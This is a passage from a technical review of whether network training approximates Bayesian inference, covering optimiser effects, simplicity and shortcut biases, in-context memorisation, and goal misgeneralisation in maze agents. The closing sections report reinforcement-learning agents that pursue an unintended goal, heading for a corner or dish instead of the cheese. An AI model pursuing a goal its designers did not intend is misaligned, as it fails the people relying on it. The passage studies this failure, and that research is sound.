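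Pakman and colleagues estimated g with the Wang-Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the settings:

1. Flip a few weights, typically between three and nine, and measure the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1, using the current estimates of g.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the resulting pair of accuracies by a factor f, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
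4. Once the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace f by its square root and continue, until f is almost 1.

An ordinary random walk would spend most of its time at accuracies that many settings share. The acceptance rule cancels this tendency exactly when the estimates of g are correct up to a constant factor, so equal visits to each accuracy indicate that the estimates are correct in this sense. To save time, Pakman and colleagues covered only settings with at most five training errors and a limited range of test accuracies, and ran several walks in parallel. The longest calculation still took 645 hours.

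Among settings with no training errors, the density peaked sharply at one test accuracy. A randomly sampled network that fits the training data would almost certainly have an accuracy near this peak, so the table uses the accuracy at the peak as the score for random sampling. Each cell gives the test accuracy for random sampling, then for full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step. The tasks have ten classes, so chance is 10%.

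| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| Digits, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| Digits, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Clothing, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Clothing, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
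| Clothing, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

For the base network on digits, the gap fell from 30.2 percentage points at 30 examples to 13.5 at 600. All six gaps were smaller at 600 examples than at 30, although the deeper network's gap on digits rose from 8.3 to 12.6 between 300 and 600. Training on small batches gave a similar pattern. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's effect on the volume of solutions matters more as data increase. This would explain why Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 examples, found a large advantage for SGD and Yang's team did not.

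The trend is less clear if we compare error rates. On digits, the randomly sampled base network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. The ratio also rose for the deeper and wider networks on digits, but it fell for all three networks on clothing. Some of the narrowing of the accuracy gap on digits therefore reflects both methods approaching 100% accuracy. Both gradient baselines used Adam, so the experiment did not test plain SGD.

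### Are data that leave a goal open scarce?

When a network is trained on few examples, the solutions that fit them vary widely in how they treat new inputs. An optimiser can then end up among solutions that behave differently from most of the others. More data remove many of these differences, so the optimiser can affect the result less. In the binary networks, the peak in test accuracy narrowed with every increase in training data.

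A large dataset can leave a goal undetermined, just as a scarce one can. Agents learned to jump and dodge from 100,000 CoinRun levels, but none of those levels distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level, so solutions that fit the training data could still differ completely in which goal they pursued. On this view, the optimiser's biases could decide the goal however long training continued.

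On the other hand, the posterior can concentrate on one goal without any disambiguating examples, since more data of the same kind can keep increasing the odds for the solution with the lower LLC. If almost all of the parameter volume that fits the training data belongs to one goal, an optimiser would need a strong bias of its own to find the other. The results from the binary networks can't settle this, because their test images came from the same source as the training images. Estimating g with a test set containing only disambiguating examples could settle it.

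### The volume around a trained network

For larger networks, researchers can estimate the volume of the region around a single solution. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose move a trained network's weights in a random direction until its outputs change by more than a set amount. They repeat this for many directions and calculate the volume from the distances moved. With n parameters, the volume depends on the average of the nth power of the distance, so a few very flat directions account for nearly all of it. Random directions almost always miss these, so the simple estimate can be millions of orders of magnitude too low. They therefore sample flat directions more often, using gradient information that the Adam optimizer stores during training, and correct for the uneven sampling.

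For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability of drawing an equivalent network from the starting distribution, called its volume, is about one in 10^360,000,000. An image classifier trained with an extra term that pushed it to do badly on some held-out images fitted its training data but generalised worse, and it ended with a smaller estimated volume than an ordinary classifier. This fits the volume hypothesis, though it is unclear how close the estimates are to the true volumes.

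Scherlis and Belrose nonetheless think the strong claim is probably false for practical networks. SGD with added noise does sample from the posterior in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary SGD also fails to match the posterior's shape within each valley of the loss. Suppose the loss curves ten times as steeply in one direction as in another. If the data dominate the prior, the posterior is about 3.2 times as wide in the shallow direction, since width varies as one over the square root of curvature. Gradient descent instead shrinks the initial spread exponentially, at a rate proportional to the curvature. By the time the spread in the shallow direction has shrunk to 37% of its original width, the spread in the steep direction has shrunk to 0.0045%, so the ratio between them is about 8,100 if they started equal.

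They find a weaker version more plausible, in which training ends in each valley with probability proportional to the valley's prior volume, but the distribution inside a valley need not be Bayesian. This would be enough to predict goals if each goal had its own valley, but not if one valley contained both goals, as in the linear model of two cues, where every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits the data.

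Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used a similar measure to study why training on little data doesn't find the solutions that training on more data does. A minimum is sharp if moving the weights a short way raises the loss. A network trained on all 60,000 images of handwritten digits also fits any 60 of them, and it reaches 97.7% test accuracy, compared with about 67.5% for a network trained on 60 alone. When Fan and colleagues measured volumes using only the loss on those 60 images, the better network occupied a much smaller region, so that solution was available but hard to find. Adding data shrank both regions, but the one around the worse network shrank faster.

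The same could be true of goals. Networks that seek the cheese wherever it lies also fit the mazes with cheese in the corner, but they may be too small a share of the networks that fit for training to reach one without examples that distinguish the two goals. This remains an analogy because Fan and colleagues added more data of the same kind rather than data that separated two goals.

They also found that, with enough data, training on a spiral-shaped classification task and on modular arithmetic sometimes reached solutions with less volume than the alternatives. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions with similar behaviour could together outweigh one large region. That would reconcile these exceptions with the volume hypothesis but make the hypothesis harder to test. The network trained on modular arithmetic also showed grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after a network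 has fitted its training data. The volume around the network shrank steadily throughout, even though earlier research had found that the final solutions to such tasks are simple algorithms. A large volume around one trained network is therefore an unreliable sign of simplicity.

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025), a follow-up by Yang's group, reports that networks that generalise have higher entropy under grokking. This is compatible with the finding by Fan's team, because entropy counts all the parameter settings with a given performance, while Fan's team measured the surroundings of one setting. The follow-up compares gradient training to cooling a liquid so quickly that it sets as a glass, which traps the network in a solution that doesn't generalise. If this is right, training can miss the bulk of the posterior by moving too fast.

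### Same data, different optimiser

The clearest evidence against the strong claim comes from changing only the optimiser. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer ReLU networks that classify points in a plane. One class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left-hand cluster. The paper proves that gradient descent learns the straight boundary, while a simplified form of Adam without momentum learns a bent one that makes fewer errors.

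They then trained networks on handwritten digits with a coloured patch in the corner. Zeros had a red patch, and ones and twos had a green patch, so colour and shape fitted the training data equally well. In the test they swapped the colours. A network trained with SGD still classified 66.6% of the images correctly by shape, and one trained with Adam classified 86% correctly. Both networks had the same architecture and training data, so a posterior defined by architecture and loss alone would predict the same result for both.

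Mingard's team had found only slight differences between optimisers, perhaps because their test images did not set one cue against another.

The earlier two-cue model shows how such a difference can arise. Its output can be written as f = 2u · A + v · B, where u and v start from independent bell curves with variance 1. The cue weights, 2u and v, then have the same prior variances as before, 4 and 1. Gradient descent changes u twice as fast as v, because u has twice the effect on the output. When the cues conflict, the trained networks' outputs match the posterior distribution exactly, with a mean of 0.6 in favour of A, and 63% of the networks follow A.

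The simplified form of Adam uses only the sign of each gradient, so it changes u and v at the same rate. The mean output in the conflict falls to 0.33, and 57% of networks follow A. Equal steps remove part of the advantage that the architecture gave to the stronger cue. Scherlis and Belrose similarly suggest that adaptive optimisers often generalise worse than SGD on ordinary tests because they partly undo the architecture's preference for simple functions.

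Adam weakens this preference without removing it. In another of Vasudeva's experiments, each image paired a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always matched the label, and the digit matched it 95% of the time. On its worst group of test images, the network trained with SGD had 0.8% accuracy and the one trained with Adam had 14.2%, so both still relied heavily on the digit.

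Other optimisers may instead strengthen the preference for simple solutions. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) examines which solutions an optimiser can settle in. Full-batch gradient descent with step size η moves away from any minimum whose largest curvature exceeds 2/η, so a step size of 0.1 excludes minima with curvature above 20, whatever their posterior probability. With small batches, stability also depends on whether the training examples curve the loss in the same directions. Solutions that use shared features tend to meet this condition, unlike those that memorise each example separately. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, imposes a stricter limit and so favours simple solutions more strongly.

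## Which of two rules does a network adopt when both fit the examples?

Changing the optimiser can change which cue a network relies on, so the Bayesian account is at best approximately right. To find out how good the approximation is, researchers train networks on examples that fit two rules, work out which rule the account predicts the networks will adopt, and test them on inputs where the rules give different answers. Several of these tests also make one rule slightly more accurate than the other, to measure how much accuracy a network gives up for a simpler rule.

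### Word order or sentence structure

An English speaker turns "My walrus does move" into a question by moving "does" to the front. The rule could be to move the first auxiliary verb or to move the main verb's auxiliary. These rules give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", which the first rule turns into "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?". The second rule is correct, and it is called hierarchical because it depends on how words group into phrases. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on sentences that fit both kinds of rule.

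The Bayesian comparison used a simpler task, making verbs agree with nouns. One rule makes the verb agree with its subject, as in "my zebra by the yaks swims", where the subject is "zebra". The other rule uses word order and makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", which would give "swim". Both rules produced the same verb forms in all the training sentences.

Ahuja and colleagues wrote a grammar for each rule. Each grammar is a set of steps for building sentences, with a probability for each choice. They added a list grammar, which stores the training sentences, and a one-state grammar, in which any kind of word can follow any other. Each extra symbol or step at least halves a grammar's prior probability. The likelihood is the probability that the grammar generates every sentence type in the training data once, where a type is a pattern such as "determiner, singular noun, verb".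 The table gives the logarithms of the prior and the likelihood, and the grammar with the highest sum is the most probable given the data.

| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Word-order | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

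With 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar fits slightly worse than the word-order grammar but is much simpler, so the account predicts hierarchical behaviour. The trained transformers chose the verb form that agreed with the subject in nearly 100% of the disambiguating sentences. With 12 types, the one-state grammar has the best balance of fit and simplicity, so the account predicts neither rule, and the transformers chose the agreeing form about 50% of the time. The same grammars came out best under 49 different settings of the prior.

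The match for 12 types is weaker than it looks. The hierarchical grammar still beats the word-order grammar there, so comparing only those two would have given the wrong prediction. In the one-state grammar, the verb does not depend on the nouns, so that grammar cannot explain the agreement in the training sentences. A search for simpler versions of the grammars found a better candidate, which allowed sentences that follow either rule. The same search reduced the hierarchical grammar's lead with 120 types from 229 to 67.

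The result also depends on counting each sentence type only once, which Ahuja and colleagues adopted from earlier work on how children learn grammar. The transformers saw 50,000 sentences, or about 417 for each of the 120 types. Each repetition of the data adds another 23 to the word-order grammar's advantage in likelihood, while its disadvantage of 252 in the prior stays fixed. The word-order grammar therefore overtakes the hierarchical grammar after about 11 repetitions, and the list grammar overtakes both after about 94. A Bayesian learner that treated all 50,000 sentences as independent evidence would have chosen the list grammar, in effect memorising the sentence types.

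The network's depth also mattered, although the comparison of grammars does not include it. Two-layer transformers trained on the 12 types almost always followed the word-order rule, while those with more than four layers showed no preference.

The training objective also affected which rule networks adopted. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) had reported that transformers strongly preferred word-order rules. Ahuja and colleagues attribute this preference to training the networks only to produce the transformed sentence. When they trained transformers to predict every word, including those of the original sentence, accuracy on questions that distinguish the two rules averaged about 75%, and some runs reached 100%. They suggest that phrase structure is the simpler explanation when a network has to account for whole sentences. This fits the Bayesian account, but they calculated posteriors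 only for the agreement task.

A single network can also contain both rules. Partway through training on questions, one transformer had 30% accuracy on the disambiguating sentences. Switching off some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words, left a smaller network with 100% accuracy, while switching off a different set left one with 0%. The full network contained both smaller networks for most of training, even as it moved towards the hierarchical rule. When the experimenters added 10,000 disambiguating examples to the 100,000 others, they could no longer find a part that followed the word-order rule.

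### Memorising tasks or learning the general method

If one network can hold two rules, its behaviour might mix them in proportion to their posterior probabilities. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of this kind for in-context learning, in which a network works out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

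In one of the three settings, each task is an urn containing balls of several types in fixed proportions. A transformer sees a sequence of balls drawn from one of D training urns and predicts the next ball. The memorising strategy is to store the proportions for all D urns and work out which urn the balls are coming from. The generalising strategy is to treat any mixture as possible and estimate the proportions from the draws so far. Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns, but only the generalising strategy works on new ones. The other two settings, linear regression and classification, involve the same choice.

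After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

η(N, D) = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL(D) − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's average loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising strategies. The researchers estimated each complexity by compressing the code and data for that strategy and taking the size of the smallest file. The predicted output is a weighted average of the two strategies' outputs, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on memorising.

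The model has three fitted parameters: α sets how quickly additional training loses its value as evidence, β sets how strongly complexity counts, and γ sets the scale of the evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the transformers' outputs for some combinations of N and D, then compared the model with the transformers on both those combinations and others. Across 72 sets of conditions, the model explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs on linear regression and agreed with 92% of their classifications. On the urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. These figures are for sequences from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave new tasks for later work.

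The exponent on N changes Bayes' rule substantially. For two fixed strategies and independent data, the evidence should grow in proportion to N, which would make α zero. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as much training counts as only ten times as much evidence. Such a discount could help explain why CoinRun agents kept improving with more disambiguating levels, even though a strict Bayesian learner would have needed only a few.

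The equation also predicts when a network will switch from generalising to memorising. Setting η to zero gives

N* = [log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ · ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

As D grows, the list of urns takes longer to describe and storing it helps less, so N* rises faster than D. For example, with α at 0.5, doubling the complexity term and halving ΔL would delay the switch by a factor of 16. The urn experiments mostly followed the predicted curve, except for the last two measured points, which Wurgaft and colleagues attribute to the schedule for reducing the learning rate.

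Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied the same switch using singular learning theory. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers that determined how inputs related to outputs, and the transformer saw up to 16 noisy input-output pairs. The transformer could memorise the training tasks or use ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the hidden numbers for any task of this kind.

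With 16 to 128 training tasks, the transformers first moved towards ridge regression and later switched to memorising, so their error on new tasks fell and then rose. With fewer than six tasks they went straight to memorising, and with 362 or more they learned ridge regression and kept it.

The free energy formula explains the temporary stage as a tradeoff between loss and the LLC. Ridge regression has a higher loss but, once there are enough tasks to memorise, a lower LLC, so the posterior favours it until there is enough data. The measured LLC of the memorising networks did rise with the number of tasks, and it passed that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the temporary stage began to appear. However, it levelled off above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected.

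The formula also implies that a network trained on any finite number of tasks should eventually memorise them, since memorising always has a slightly lower loss. The networks trained on 362 or more tasks showed no sign of this. Carroll and colleagues say the reason may be limited capacity, too little training, or a real difference between gradient training and Bayesian inference. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many urns, so the switch may take longer than the experiments lasted.

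### When the simplest cue wins despite its errors

The simpler solution was the more general one in these experiments, but it can also be a shortcut, a cue that works in training and fails elsewhere. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in each image. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half identified the class. Four kinds of image network relied entirely on the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change their answers, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

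They also built artificial data in which they could measure each cue's simplicity exactly, by counting the fewest straight pieces needed in a boundary that separates the classes. One cue needed a single straight boundary. For each of the other 249, the classes alternated across five bands, so the boundary needed four pieces. Each cue alone was enough for perfect accuracy, yet scrambling all 249 complex cues left the network's performance perfect, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance.

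The results so far agree with the Bayesian account. But the researchers then made the simple cue less reliable, so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, while each seven-band cue continued to predict all of them. The networks still did not use the complex cues and reached 94% to 95% accuracy on test data. Without the simple cue, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100%.

This result is harder to explain. The networks classified 98% to 99.9% of the training examples correctly, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions to the simple rule. The simple cue gave no information about the labels of 10% of the examples, and memorising each of those labels takes about one bit. With 10,000 examples, the simple rule and its exceptions would therefore require about 1,000 bits more than the simple rule alone. A Bayesian learner should prefer a seven-band rule unless that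 rule is over 1,000 bits more complex for the network than the simple rule, and this threshold rises in proportion to the number of examples.

Training may instead have missed a solution that the posterior favoured. In a simplified case with two fully reliable cues, one straight and one three-band, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues prove that gradient descent barely changes the weights on the three-band cue. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the images that joined digits to photographs and reports networks that do attend to the photographs, so such solutions exist even if ordinary training tends to miss them.

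Slow training can have the same effect as a strong prior. In Paren's experiments on parity rules, larger transformers with 30 times as many examples and twice as many training steps did worse than smaller ones. Accuracy on the training examples was low too, so the transformers had not finished learning the rule, and their failure is weak evidence of which fitting rule they would have adopted.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the amount of data as the deciding factor. Their ideal learner follows the minimum description length principle and picks the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

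total cost = L(rule) + N × (excess bits per label)

Suppose a reliable rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per label. The learner should switch to the reliable rule at 50,000 examples. If the rule saves only 0.01 bits per label, the switch should happen at 500,000 examples.

More data can also make the learner abandon the reliable rule. Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. Colour was a simple but unreliable cue, while small watermarks gave extra information to a network that memorised many patterns. Both cues could fail if the mix of image sources changed. The theory predicts that networks will use colour when data are scarce, the shape of the digit as data increase, and eventually the watermarks as well. The networks switched cues in the same order as the ideal learner. A preference for simplicity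 therefore makes a network less likely to adopt the intended rule when a shortcut is simpler, and more likely to adopt it when the shortcut is more complex.

### When a prominent cue beats a reliable one

A network can also adopt a cue because it is easy to detect. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They gave networks 3,200 examples containing two cues. One predicted the label 90% of the time, while the other was less reliable but had a larger effect on the input values.

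In one test, the less reliable cue was right 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong as the other cue's. The networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would. This bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in linear ones. It also appeared in an image network when the two cues were the colours of a circle and a square. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that was the less reliable cue.

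Multiplying a signal by 64 hardly changes the length of a program that uses it, so an account based on program length misses this effect. An account based on the network's own function prior can include it, because a network with random weights responds more to larger signals. But the prior would have to be very strong. For a learner choosing between "follow the 90% cue" and "follow the 85% cue", each example favours the more reliable cue by about 0.098 in log-odds on average, so 3,200 examples favour it by more than 10¹³⁵ to one. Function priors can span hundreds of orders of magnitude, so a preference strong enough to outweigh this evidence is possible, but no one measured it here. The networks could also blend the cues, which would require a less extreme prior.

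Hermann and colleagues explain the bias with the neural tangent kernel of a very wide two-layer network. For ReLU units, their approximation gives more influence to the cue with the larger product a · μ, where a is the strength of the cue's signal and μ is its reliability, measured as the distance of its average value from zero in standard deviations. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, compared with 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, so the 85% cue has more influence once its signal is more than about 1.24 times as strong. The approximation predicts the direction of the bias but not its size in a trained network.

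They also prove that linear networks have no such bias by their measure. A linear model did favour the stronger cue in the earlier two-cue calculation, but the cues never disagreed in training there. In these experiments the cues sometimes disagreed, and a linear model could learn from those cases how much weight to give each cue.

Even a linear model can lean on a shortcut when the examples that contradict it are rare. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study data that form separate clusters. When the clusters' centres lie at right angles to each other, the size of the weight on the direction of cluster k is

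w_k = π_k · m / (σ² + π_k · m²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m the distance of its centre from zero and σ² the spread within clusters. Take m = 1, with 45% of the data in a cluster where the shortcut works and 5% in one where it fails. If σ² is 1, the weights are about 0.31 and 0.05. If σ² is 0.01, they are about 0.98 and 0.83, so the first is only about 1.2 times the second instead of 6.5 times.

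The formula describes the linear function with the lowest squared error on the whole distribution, and it involves no prior or optimiser. Some reliance on shortcuts therefore comes from how rarely the training data contradict them, and researchers have to rule this out before attributing the reliance to a preference for simplicity. However, Lim and colleagues find a link between shortcut reliance and the kernel on standard image datasets, where the shortcuts were less predictive than the intended features but aligned better with the kernel components that networks learn fastest.

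### Predicting the choice or explaining it afterwards

Testing the Bayesian account requires a measure of complexity that does not depend on the choice it is supposed to predict. The experiments differ in how well they meet this condition.

| Study | Measured without the trained networks | Taken from the trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | Scores of the grammars | Nothing |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Compressed size and loss of each strategy | α, β and γ |
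| Carroll and colleagues | Loss of each ideal strategy | LLC of each solution |
| Shah, Tamuly and colleagues | Number of straight pieces | Nothing |
| Hermann and colleagues, artificial data | Strength and reliability of each cue | Nothing |

Measures that need no trained network still leave some choices to the researcher. Ahuja and colleagues fitted nothing to their transformers, but their prediction depended on which grammars they compared and on counting sentence types instead of sentences. With only two training sets, a wrong choice was unlikely to show up. The number of straight pieces ranks the cues in advance, but it can't be used to predict how many errors a simple cue can make before a network abandons it.

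Three fitted numbers alone could not reproduce the outputs of networks across so many conditions, so Wurgaft and colleagues did more than fit a curve. They also used their equation to predict that the switch to memorising would come disproportionately later with more tasks, and they checked this separately. But the fitted β fell as they widened the networks, which means the penalty for complexity was smaller in wider networks. Predicting the behaviour of a new architecture would therefore require either training some examples of it first or a theory that gives β.

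Carroll and colleagues were explaining a pattern that other researchers had already reported. They measured the LLCs on networks that had finished training. Because the LLC depends on a network's architecture, it is undefined for an ideal strategy that no network has learned. Their results support the proposed trade-off, but they could not have used the trade-off to calculate when the switch would happen.

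In Hermann and colleagues' work on photographs of birds, the networks relied on the background more than its reliability justified. The researchers concluded that the background must be more available than the bird, but by itself this conclusion only gives the result a name. They then reduced the background's availability by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or taking out its colour. As they had expected, the networks became better at recognising birds in front of the wrong background.

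## Which goal does an agent adopt when two goals earn the same reward?

When a network classifies a labelled image, the likelihood in Bayes' rule is the probability it gives the correct label. An agent in a maze has no correct answers to compare its moves with, only occasional rewards, so the Bayesian account needs a substitute for the likelihood. Elliott and colleagues use regret. They prove a version of the free energy formula for rewards and test its predictions in the cheese maze.

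### Regret in place of a likelihood

Elliott and colleagues start from a principle in control theory that treats a low cost like a high probability. The cost of an episode τ is its regret,

g(τ) = V*(s₀) − r(τ)

where V*(s₀) is the best expected return from the starting arrangement s₀, and r(τ) is the return the agent earned. An episode with regret g counts as if it had a likelihood of e^(−g).

One complication is that the agent's own policy produces the data. The network changes throughout training, so episode i came from an earlier network with weights wᵢ. To judge a candidate network w by these episodes, the theory reweights them:

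G_n(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] · g(τᵢ)

Here q_w(τ) is the probability that network w produces episode τ. If the episode includes a move up that the earlier network made with probability 0.5, that step doubles the episode's weight when the candidate always goes up there, and makes the weight zero when the candidate never does. The probabilities of the maze's responses cancel out of the ratio, so the weight depends only on the two networks' probabilities for each action.

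The generalised posterior is then

p(w | D_n) ∝ exp(−n · G_n(w)) · φ(w)

where φ is the prior over weights. The theorem states that, as episodes accumulate, the posterior probability of the region around a policy depends on its regret and its LLC, just as it depended on loss and LLC in the original free energy formula. The posterior therefore switches from a simple policy to a more complex one with lower regret when the number of episodes passes a critical value n* given by

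n* / log n* = (difference in LLC) / (difference in regret)

The theorem's main assumption is that no possible episode has negative regret. A lottery violates this assumption because a winning ticket returns more than the best expected return. A deterministic environment such as the maze satisfies it if the network can represent an optimal policy. For suboptimal policies, the theorem also requires a condition on the variance of the regret estimates, and researchers have to verify that condition case by case.

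### Three policies in turn

The experiment used the 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls. In a share α of episodes, the cheese and the mouse started at random squares, and in the rest the cheese was in the top-left corner. The training method, REINFORCE, makes each action more likely in proportion to the discounted reward that followed it. Networks typically passed through three policies:

1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is, and wastes moves against the walls.
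2. The mouse takes a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way.
3. The mouse goes straight to the cheese.

Each policy lasted for a long stretch of training before the next quickly replaced it. Elliott and colleagues estimated LLCs in 25 runs with α at 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98. The mean rose from 28 under the first policy to 126 under the second and 329 under the third, while regret fell at each change. The LLC did not change in proportion to regret, and it drifted down late in training while the mouse's behaviour stayed the same, so it was not just another measure of regret. The overall size of the weights, a cruder measure of complexity, rose steadily rather than in steps.

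The discount factor also had the effect the formula implies. When it is closer to 1, wasted moves reduce the return less, so the second policy's advantage over the first is smaller. In a fit to the training runs at α = 0.6, the second policy appeared after about 740 training steps with a discount factor of 0.97 and about 990 with 0.98. At 0.99, the networks skipped it.

The timing is much harder to reconcile with the theory. In a random episode, the second policy reaches the cheese only if the cheese is directly above the mouse, directly to its left, or both above and to the left, which is true of 4,235 of the 14,520 arrangements, or 29%. With a discount factor of 0.98, the policy's average regret is about 0.62 in random episodes and 0.37 over all episodes. The LLC gap of about 203 then gives n* / log n* ≈ 540, so the posterior should switch to the third policy after about 4,600 episodes.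 Each training step used 9,600 episodes. In the run that Elliott and colleagues plot, the mouse was still heading for the corner at step 2,000, after about 19 million episodes.

Counting each unit of regret about one two-thousandth as much could close the gap. The theory allows this because it doesn't fix how reward converts into probability. Multiplying every reward by ten changes no optimal policy, yet it makes the posterior switch sooner. Alternatively, the delay may reflect how slowly gradient training moves and have little to do with evidence. Elliott and colleagues present their predictions as qualitative and leave open how the posterior relates to gradient training. Their experiment supports the predicted order of the policies but not a prediction of when each appears.

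### When the tie is exact

When α is 0.6, the training data identify the cheese as the goal, and the mouse eventually goes to it. Goal misgeneralisation concerns the case where α is 0, so the second and third policies both have zero regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training in this case produces a mouse that goes to the corner. Elliott and colleagues cite this result and attribute goal misgeneralisation to a preference for simple policies.

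The LLCs of 126 and 329 are for α = 0.6, so they support that explanation less than they seem to. A change in the weights that spoils the route to cheese in the fourth row raises the regret at α = 0.6 but not at α = 0, so many of the constraints behind the LLC of 329 disappear at α = 0. The two solutions might even belong to one connected region of equally good weights, and comparing two separate LLCs would then be the wrong calculation.

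Elliott and colleagues estimated LLCs using only corner mazes, for networks trained with larger values of α. The estimates often spiked or changed slope suddenly when a network switched from the second policy to the third, even though both policies are optimal in those mazes. But these estimates varied much more, both within and between runs, and they do not show which policy has the lower LLC. The account's central prediction about the maze therefore remains untested.

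Other experiments test ties by changing the network's input. In a second maze from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and touching either one ends the episode. The two goals are symmetric except in how the input represents them. The input is a stack of grids, with one grid marking the cheese and six identical grids marking the dish. With only one dish grid, standard training mostly produced agents that pursued the cheese, even if mazes that separated the cheese from the dish were rare. Adding more copies of the dish grid made the agent much more likely to pursue the dish.

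This is the clearest evidence here that the learner's prior affects the choice of goal. The copies changed the function prior but not the mazes, the rewards, or the length of the description "go to the dish". In a linear model with independent weights of equal variance, six copies give the dish six times the prior variance of the cheese, so the dish receives 6/7 of the weight when the two always coincide. But the copies also speed up learning about the dish, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the prior from the effect of the path training takes.

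If two cues have equal prior probability, the account predicts that training runs will divide between them. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes with a black background. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Computer images store yellow as equal amounts of red and green, so an agent could find the line using either colour channel. When given a choice between a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The even split fits a posterior with equal odds, and the undecided agents resemble the blends that a kernel produces. This is weak evidence for the account, though, because almost any unbiased random process would also produce an even split.

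The experiment is more informative about which goals to compare. Langosco and colleagues had found that agents trained on a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line, apparently choosing colour over shape. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. Most of the apparent preference for colour or shape seems to have come from the colour channel through which an agent had learned to detect its target, so a prediction that considers only "yellow" and "line" may leave out the goal the network learns. In Brown and Young's mazes, by contrast, agents usually generalised by shape more than by colour.

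Rare outcomes also matter, and even an accurate prediction of the most probable goal would miss them. Of 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### How many contrary mazes does it take?

A few mazes in which the two goals earn different rewards should be enough to decide between them, and a Bayesian reasoner that has watched an expert needs only one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many such mazes an agent needs. Their mazes had random inner walls, and standard training drew new mazes from a fixed distribution for 200 million steps, or about 1.56 million mazes at 256 mazes per 32,768 steps.

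| Share of disambiguating mazes | Approximate number drawn | Standard training | Training on high-regret mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 156,000 | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese |
| 1% | 15,600 | Often goes to the corner | Goes to the cheese |
| 0.001% | 16 | Goes to the corner | Strongest version goes to the cheese |

Standard training therefore failed even with about 15,600 contrary mazes. It also needed about 10% contrary examples in a third environment, where a mouse collects keys to open chests and can come to value the keys too much. In the environment with cheese on a dish, 1% was enough.

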